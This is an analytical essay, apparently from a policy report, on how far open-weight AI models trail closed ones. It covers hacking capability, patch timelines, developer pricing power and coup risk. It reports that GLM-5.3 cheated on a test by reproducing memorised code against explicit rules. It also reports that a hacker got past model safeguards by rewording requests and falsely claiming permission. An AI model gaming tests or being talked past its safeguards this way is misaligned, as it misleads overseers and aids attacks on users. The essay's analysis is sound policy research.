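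Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these results. Its 29 September assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), states that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. That comparison favours Anthropic's way of releasing models over its competitor's. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after GLM-5.3's launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

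Evidence of GLM-5.3's ability also comes from sources other than Z.ai's rivals. Z.ai's motive is the opposite of Anthropic's, since it wants customers to trust its model. It also wants high scores, but Japan's institute came within about two points of its ExploitBench result. It is also awkward for Anthropic to report that a free model nearly equals one that it restricts to selected customers. How much danger GLM-5.3 adds is more open to dispute, and the developers' statements deserve less weight on that question.

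**Finding flaws.** Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, about the same as the 83.8% it reports for Mythos 5, the newer and stronger Mythos model. But GLM-5.3 may have relied partly on memory. The security company Irregular tested whether it could find flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

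Using memorised code broke no rules in those runs. GLM-5.3 cheated in a separate test, where it repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after Irregular had explicitly forbidden this. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can find flaws in unfamiliar software, and a lead of 0.7 points between two models means very little.

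**Attacking networks.** In another set of tests, Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attacks, modelled partly on real incidents. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a slightly different set. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag was about eight months if GPT-5.2 was already as good as GLM-5.3 on these attacks, and shorter if only later closed models reached that level. Neither set of results includes Mythos Preview, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 has matched it.

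Finding and exploiting unknown flaws is the ability closest to what Anthropic originally demonstrated, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can do it as well. In ExploitBench, the evaluator tells the model where the flaw is. Japan's institute says its results do not establish an ability to discover new flaws.

Naam's forecast of about four months was therefore almost exactly right for exploit writing. GLM-5.3 was announced a week after his four months ended, and its weights came out about two weeks later. Mollick's range was at least three months too long on this measure. He could still be right about the complete ability, from finding an unknown flaw to finishing an attack, because his range doesn't begin until December 2026.

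Whether the forecast by Z.ai's founder came true depends even more on the measure. In general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index in November, so an open model rivaled Fable before the end of the year. In exploit writing, GLM-5.3 was still 24 points behind the model underlying Fable in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after these hacking tests and may have narrowed that gap, although Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data.

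## How much protection does the delay give?

A little under five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at writing exploits. How much that delay protected people depends on what defenders could repair before it ended.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this period an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Toner argues that matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to stop an ability from spreading would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to prevent the spread indefinitely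 would fail and damage freedom, and that governments should use the delay to prepare instead.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. In July 2026, AISI applied this general idea to hacking under the name "preparation time". Its estimate of the lag implied four to seven months to prepare.

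Toner's buffer can be longer than AISI's preparation time because it begins when people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it. AISI starts counting when a closed model with the ability is released.

### A sum for a single flaw

For one software flaw, the protection is

useful time = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

If the result is positive, users have the fix before attackers have an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw. If it is negative, users are exposed for that many days.

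Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. The time users need to install a patch can only be estimated from a disclosure convention. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. If no patch appears, they publish 90 days after discovery. A month is a reasonable assumption for finding flaws, since most of Anthropic's partners had each found hundreds of serious ones after one month with the model.

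With a lag of five months, or 150 days, the sum comes out like this:

| | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 150 days | 150 days |
| Find | 30 | 30 |
| Fix | 14 | 90 |
| Install | 45 | 45 |
| Useful time left | 61 days | −15 days |

To fix a flaw in time, defenders would have to find it by day 91 at the quick pace, or by day 15 at the slow pace.

Even the slow case may be optimistic. Researchers wait 45 days, but some machines go without updates for much longer. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have fixed. When Anthropic published that average in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported.

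### What defenders did with the time in 2026

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to its Mythos models. The programme began in April with about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain widely used software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

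The count has since grown. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Raters have so far judged more than 33,000 of them serious. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

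Most defenders had much less than five months, however. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) opened a limited form of access to business customers in August. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model, the groups had these head starts:

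| Defenders | Access from | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 partners | 7 April | 143 days |
| About 150 more partners | 2 June | 87 days |
| Business customers, for scanning their own code | 21 August | 7 days |
| Vetted security teams, under a wider programme | 6 October | None (39 days late) |

The quick repair takes 89 days, so the partners who joined in June had no time to spare even if everything went well. Anthropic said then that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai had a model comparable at writing exploits in less than three months.

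Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners. It protects more than those partners, because a repair in widely used software helps everyone who installs it. Defenders outside the programme could also use weaker public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

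Open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work, have been much slower to fix flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November lists 37,966 possible flaws found by its models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws and patched 629, or about 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since then. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws.

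VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and it doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic implied. But this count doesn't distinguish flaws that were never useful to attackers from flaws that defenders fixed in time. It also excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public, which an attacker with an equally good model might find first.

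In Glasswing, a few months of early access were enough to find a very large number of flaws, but not to fix most of those in open-source software.

### A fix can give the flaw away

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users. Anyone who reads the change may be able to work out the flaw it fixes. Security researchers call the time between publication and delivery the patch gap. Exploiting it used to require rare skills or a frontier model.

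In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), with their colleagues at Epoch AI, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of someone who merely visited a malicious web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

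Some details make the result less alarming. The Firefox project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, non-public flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome also cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider that failure strong evidence of safety, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

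No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

The experiment implies that when developers repair a flaw after the lag has run out, users have at most two days of protection once the fix is published. If the fix spends a week in public code before users receive it, they are exposed for at least five days, however long ago the closed model appeared. The same may be true of software whose code is private, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from compiled Windows programs. Nobody has published such a test with an open-weight model.

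Mozilla and Google now ship browser updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow, and they recommend keeping each security fix private until it is ready to ship. A defender who uses the delay to speed up updates will still benefit after it ends, whereas repairing existing flaws helps less over time as programmers write new code.

### Harms that take years to fix

Some defences take longer to put in place than any plausible lag. Toner's examples for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing broad antiviral drugs or a universal flu vaccine. She offers them as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. A government might improve screening within a year or two, but scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for far longer than that.

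A closed model gives defenders less of a head start in biology than in cybersecurity, because it can find a software flaw and write the repair but cannot manufacture and distribute masks. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology tasks. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, though users can remove such refusals anyway. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

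Weaknesses in cryptography can be fixed, but slowly. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, programmers have to replace the algorithms and cannot fix them as they would an ordinary bug.

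The urgency is unclear because the statement names no algorithm. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, while the three agencies together found no immediate and widespread threat.

In 2024, the US standards agency published its first post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect these replacements. But governments' deadlines for switching run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*. The two companies have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

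Suppose open-weight models could find the same weaknesses by early May 2027, five months after the statement. If the two companies finished switching at the end of June, they would be almost two months late, and an organisation that waited until 2035 would be about eight years late. The real date could be much later, since open-weight models trail further in hard mathematics, or earlier, since the companies made the discoveries some time before announcing them. If the weaknesses affect encryption itself, switching also would not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

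Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to lengthen this lag by restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. Anthropic was more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Secrecy may slow others down, but they now know that there is something to find, as they did after OpenAI released o1.

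In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published a day before the joint statement that cites it, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she does not think current encryption is failing and wants more adaptable defences. If system owners could quickly swap one algorithm for another, that would shorten the slowest part of the sum, both for this weakness and for the next.

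### Do open models help defenders as much as attackers?

Defenders without early access benefit from the lag only through other people's repairs. They start on the same day as the attackers, and may start later if the closed models refuse to help.

When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Z.ai also argues that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, saying that an open world needs "an open shield". It claims that its models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks that is overstated, The Next Web reports.

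Closed developers can also help more defenders if they are willing to vet applicants. In one of Anthropic's tests, reported by The Hacker News, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with basic defensive access. They blocked none for users approved for authorised attack testing, and the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. But approval takes time, and a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer may never apply.

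Equal access still favours attackers at first. GLM-5.3 took at most two days to turn a published fix into an attack, while making and installing a fix took 59 days even in the quick case. Defenders may gain more in the long run, when they can find flaws before they ship a program. So the argument for giving defenders open models is strongest for organisations that could not get a closed one. It is a weak argument for releasing a dangerous ability while most repairs are still pending.

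Uren, writing for Lawfare, goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a careless young hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. The hacker reworded those requests and claimed to have permission. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems.

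His example shows a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that closed models' safeguards work until the open-weight model arrives. This hacker faced no delay. Newer safeguards appear to be stronger, at least in Anthropic's own tests. Even if containment must eventually fail, a few months' delay is still valuable to anyone who uses the time. Toner agrees with Uren about the long run and supports short delays for this reason.

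It is unclear whether defenders will use the time. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of "a limited window" for strengthening defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) points out that the companies made no commitments and set no deadlines. Six days earlier, Anthropic had announced a more specific measure, $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

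### Holding back only the dangerous abilities

A longer lag for everything would also deprive ordinary users of better open-weight models. Two Chinese developers have tried narrower measures.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. People could still use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service in the meantime, so the delay was only a minor inconvenience to them.

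The two-week delay also gave little protection. Writing one patch takes two weeks on average, which leaves users no time to install it. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had already finished searching for flaws and the repairs had been ready to ship.

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would have gained. Moonshot announced the two models 99 days apart. If the score had risen steadily over that time, 9.5 points would represent about 16 days of progress. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that filtering delayed this ability by weeks, about as long as Z.ai's postponement did.

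The lost ability may also be easy to restore. A well-funded group could train Kimi's published weights further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, though an ordinary criminal probably could not. Ament and colleagues, citing early test results, thought that even the filtered model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the one on Firefox.

A developer could also leave out the training that teaches these skills most directly. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. Omitting such training would not remove the skills entirely, because general coding skill also helps with hacking. It might reduce them more than filtering text would, but nobody has published a comparison.

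### Protection at each size of lag

The table applies the two repair times, 89 and 165 days, to an example of each size of lag:

| Case | Example | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 60 days | 29 days short | 105 days short |
| Short lag | 150 days | 61 days to spare | 15 days short |
| Long lag | 540 days | 451 days to spare | 375 days to spare |
| Growing lag | 150 days and rising | More to spare each year | Soon enough time |

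At **near parity**, defenders don't have time to finish even quick repairs before an open model catches up, so they have to start before the closed model's release. If Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview as soon as its own staff had it, the first Glasswing partners would have had six more weeks. Toner recommends better forecasts of specific abilities so that defenders can begin slow work, such as speeding up updates, before anyone has the model.

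A short lag, roughly the position in 2026, protects people whose software comes from a company with early access and updates automatically. Users of volunteer-run software, or of hospital and factory equipment that owners seldom update, get much less protection. The work of fixing flaws also overlaps, because OpenAI and Anthropic together release about three new models during a five-month lag, and each may find flaws that the last one missed.

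A long lag of a year or two would be enough for most software repairs and for some biological measures, such as better DNA screening. The companies could also finish switching to new cryptography in that time, but a government that took until 2035 would still be years late.

If the open-weight lag grew, defenders would have the most time to prepare against open-weight models. But abilities can also spread in other ways, and Anthropic's warning in June was about any company releasing a model like Mythos without adequate safeguards. A rival's poorly protected closed model could end the preparation time while the lag was still growing.

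## How much power does the lag leave to frontier developers?

While a closed model is ahead of every open-weight one, people can get its most advanced capabilities only from its developer or a few rivals. The developer can charge a high price for them, decide who may use them, or keep them for itself. A short lag limits these three powers to different degrees. The developer can charge that high price only until an equally good open-weight model appears, but what it does alone with the model before then may be impossible to undo.

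### What a customer will pay for a lead

A customer has reason to pay extra for a closed model only while

*v* + *s* > *d*

Here *d* is how much more the closed model costs each month, *v* is what its extra ability is worth to the customer each month, and *s* is what the customer saves each month by not having to switch.

Real prices give an idea of *d*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, half of what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose a company sends 900 million tokens a month and gets 100 million back. It would pay $2,800 for Kimi and $5,600 for Opus, so *d* is $2,800. If its programmers cost $100 an hour, Opus is worth the difference once it saves them 28 hours a month more than Kimi would. A company that only sorts customers' emails into categories probably gains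 nothing from Opus, since both models do that well enough. (The example assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a job, which is often untrue.)

For some customers *v* may even be negative. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and ownership among the reasons for adopting open weights. A hospital, for example, might accept a weaker model to keep its records on its own machines.

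The lag limits how long a developer can earn money from a given lead. If an open-weight model matches Opus after five months, Anthropic will have collected an extra $14,000 from the company in the example. With a lag of 18 months, it would have collected about $50,000 extra. Once an open-weight model has caught up, the company's only reason to stay with Anthropic is *s*.

But Anthropic will have released better models by then. A customer who always uses the newest closed model stays about one lag, *L* months, ahead of the best open-weight model. If each month of progress is worth *g* dollars a month to that customer, they will pay up to roughly *gL* + *s* dollars a month more for the closed model. If the lag halves but each month of progress becomes twice as valuable, the developer can charge as much as before.

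### Prices in 2026

Prices don't closely follow index scores. In September 2026 Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price. It also found an open-weight model two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30% of the price. If both comparisons involve the same open-weight model, Fable 5 cost twice as much as the closed leader and scored a point lower.

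Customers who paid for Fable 5 presumably wanted something that the index hardly measures. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, so Fable's work should win about 63% of direct comparisons. Closed models also do better with very long texts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

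Open-weight models are not always cheaper, either. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla calls this increase the first in an open model's list price.

Competition between hosts limits such increases. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They found up to 19 companies offering the same open-weight model, and models with more hosts tended to be cheaper. By contrast, the five providers of Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price.

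Closed developers can also restore a lead quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its Intelligence Index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (both 53) and three points below Opus 5.5. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unless Artificial Analysis changed the index in between, the gap nearly quadrupled in six weeks, which again strengthened the case for paying extra for a closed model.

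### Revenue grew while the lag stayed short

Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that spread in the summer of 2026. If open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost, models might become as interchangeable as brands of petrol, and the closed developers' profit margins would collapse.

Frontier developers' revenue had not collapsed by the autumn of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports, from a securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue grew this much even though most estimates of the lag over that year were between two and eight months.

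The most likely explanation is that *g* rose. In Interconnects, Lambert calls coding agents the first area where a huge market will keep paying a substantial premium for better models. He would pay $2,000 a month for these tools himself. When a model does hours of skilled work, a slightly better one can save far more in wages than it costs.

Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because customers had no real open-weight alternative for most of that year. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from July and August, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47% in the same period, though growth that fast would have slowed anyway.

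High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that has to spend everything it earns on staying ahead has less freedom than you would expect from its sales.

Open-weight models have gained a large share of use but little of the revenue. In Nagle and Yue's data from 2025, they processed about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4% of the revenue, so closed models earned about six times as much per token. In July 2026, Mozilla put open models' share of real-world use at roughly a third and their share of revenue again at 4%. If Mozilla's two figures describe the same period, the ratio had risen to about twelve, but the 4% may be the 2025 figure.

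By August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog, puts open models' share of the tokens it could classify at 69%. OpenRouter makes switching between models easy and handles only about 1% of the market, so these figures probably overstate how much of the whole market has moved to open models. Where switching is this easy, much of the cheap, high-volume work goes to open models, while the work people pay most for stays with closed ones.

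### Why customers stay when they could pay less

Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid more for a model that did worse on tests. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored higher on GPQA's science questions, 75% to 67%, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, customers used the open ones 63% to 88% less than the closed ones.

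The lag can't explain why customers don't use open models more. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Eastwood notes that open models were catching up within 13 weeks, compared with 27 a year earlier. Nagle and Yue suggest other reasons. Benchmarks may miss reliability or style, and customers who switch would have to rewrite instructions adapted to one model. An established company also gives them someone to hold responsible if things go wrong. Some customers haven't noticed the newer models, or wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

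Nagle and Yue simulated moving customers from closed models to open ones wherever the open model was both better and cheaper. Average prices fell by about 70%, which would save $24.8 billion a year across the whole market if OpenRouter were typical. This probably overestimates the money wasted, because it leaves out the cost of switching. *How far behind are open models?* also found that open models do less well on private tests, so some of the "better" models may have been worse in use. Customers could also have made some of the savings by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

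Mozilla's developer survey also suggests that *s* is large. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about the challenges of open models, 27% named infrastructure costs, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and only 17% named poor performance. A shorter lag would help with performance, but better tools for running open models might do more to take business from closed developers.

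Habit can also work against the closed developers. Lambert observes that companies that set up a good enough open model often never replace it. A closed developer that loses a task this way may not win it back with a better model.

### What can a refused customer use instead?

A developer can refuse a customer to prevent misuse, to protect its own products, or because a government orders it to. The customer then has these alternatives:

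| Alternative | How far behind the public frontier | Who could still cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's closed model | Often level or nearly so | That developer |
| A large open-weight model from a hosting company | About 3 to 8 months | The host, though there are others |
| A large open-weight model on the customer's own servers | About 3 to 8 months | Nobody, once it is running |
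| A small open-weight model on one consumer graphics card | 6 to 12 months in 2025, perhaps more now | Nobody, once it is running |

When a closed developer refuses a customer, the closest substitute is usually another closed model. Open-weight models matter most when the closed developers all refuse for the same reason. For example, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the closed developers' safeguards blocked its investigation of a break-in.

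The lag determines how much such a customer loses. At the current pace, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as those the best closed model can, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

The lag is also how long a frontier developer can keep a particular ability from people by restricting access to its model. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, almost five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic could still withhold its own model, but it could no longer keep people from getting that level of skill at writing exploits.

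Lambert expects frontier developers to delay outside programmers' access to their best models, to save scarce computing capacity, prevent distillation and favour more profitable uses. A software company might then have to compete with Anthropic's own products while renting an older Anthropic model. Open-weight models limit how long a developer can delay access. If the rented model is further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model, customers have a reason to leave.

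### Having the weights and being able to run them

Downloaded weights are useless without enough hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). If each takes half a byte, as in common compressed formats, the model fills 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 44 of them would be needed just to hold Kimi K3. At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, they would cost almost $110,000.

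Smaller models need less hardware but are further behind the frontier. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. A Qwen model with about 31 billion weights scored 53 on that year's Intelligence Index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which was less than eight months old. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Open-weight models of any size trailed by only about three months on average in those years, so having to fit on one card may have added three to nine months to the lag.

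The lag on consumer hardware may have grown since then. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If the forecast is right, people with one gaming card would get that level of ability about two years after OpenAI's customers did.

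Most people who want a large open-weight model therefore rent it, which is getting cheaper. By Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. But renters still depend on someone else's computers. Krywko reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve those customers. Having other hosts protects people if one company refuses to serve them, but a general shortage of chips would affect every host.

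### Could a lead of months be decisive?

A company could also use its best model to gain power directly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a state. In the past, such a group needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems might do their work instead. The danger would be greatest if the systems were loyal to a few leaders, perhaps secretly, or if only a few people had access to the strongest abilities in areas such as hacking, strategy and weapons development.

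The lag mainly affects frontier developers' exclusive access to the most capable models. Even a three-month lead could matter for a coup because, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out, AI may come to automate AI research. If that made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Forty months before December 2026, the best public model was GPT-4, and a group with today's models would have a very large advantage in a world that had only GPT-4.

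The group would also need to finish its plan before others could stop it. Breaking into computer networks might take days, but building weapons in large numbers would take much longer than a lead of a few months. The lead need not last after the plan succeeds, because a group that already controls the army does not lose that control when somebody publishes an equally good model.

The main reply is that others with near-equal models could detect the attempt and resist it. If only a frontier model can find a hidden break-in, the break-in stays secret for about as long as the lag, unless the intruders keep using newer models to hide it. Opponents could also use their own models to repair networks or work out what the group was planning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly accept this reasoning, since they recommend giving several independent institutions access to advanced abilities.

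Very few people knew of the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI had each found them, so neither company could be sure that it alone knew. The check on each company came from a closed rival of about equal ability, not from an open-weight model. The gap between the top two closed developers may therefore matter as much as the open-weight lag for preventing one company from acting alone.

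Even with equally capable models, the two sides would not have equal power. A leader with ten times as much computing power can run ten times as many copies of the same model. If the leading group includes a head of government, its opponents may see what is happening and still lack the force to stop it. The lag should also be measured from the leader's unreleased models, which may make it several months longer than the public figure.

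Evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead of a few months is not decisive by itself. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, far short of a tenfold rise, and the gap between open and closed models did not clearly widen during the year. In Interconnects, Lambert also calls it overblown to claim that self-improving AI will give closed developers an unassailable advantage. But whether a lead is decisive depends on the pace of progress as much as on the length of the lag. If the leader's research sped up several times over and its followers' did not, the same lead could become dangerous before published measurements showed it.

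### Developers' power at each size of lag

The table shows what an example of each size of lag would mean at today's pace and at ten times that pace:

| Case | Example | The closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of | Lead if progress were ten times as fast, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 2 months | 1.5 | 20 months |
| Short lag | 5 months | 2.6 | 50 months |
| Long lag | 18 months | 32 | 15 years |
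| Growing lag | 5 months and rising | 2.6 and rising | 50 months and rising |

When open-weight models nearly match a frontier developer's models, the developer's prices depend mostly on switching costs, good service and the products built around its models. Refusing a customer achieves little if that customer can rent a large open-weight model. The developer could still gain a dangerous lead if progress suddenly became much faster or if its unreleased models were far ahead.

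If the lag is short, as Lambert thinks is most likely, a developer can keep charging a premium as long as it keeps releasing better models, so it has to keep raising money for the next one. Refusals harm customers who need the newest abilities, such as security teams, but the harm fades within months as open models catch up.

A long lag would make refusals far more serious. A customer who had to fall back on an 18-month-old model could give it only tasks about 1/32 as long as those a frontier model could handle. A developer could earn money from each new ability for a year or more, and competition between closed developers would become the main limit on its prices.

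If the lag kept growing, customers whom closed developers refuse to serve would be worse off each year. Prices might still stay moderate if three or four closed developers remained level with one another. The leader would have the most power if its closed rivals fell behind too, since customers would have no close substitute and nobody else could reliably use their own models to detect what it was doing.

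## How does the lag change what states can demand of one another?

A state can pressure another by withholding something the other needs. In 2026 the American government could cut foreigners off from the best closed models and restrict chip sales, while the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. The strength of each threat depends on what the other side could use instead, and so partly on the lag. But two different lags are involved, and the policy debate often confuses them.

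### The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag

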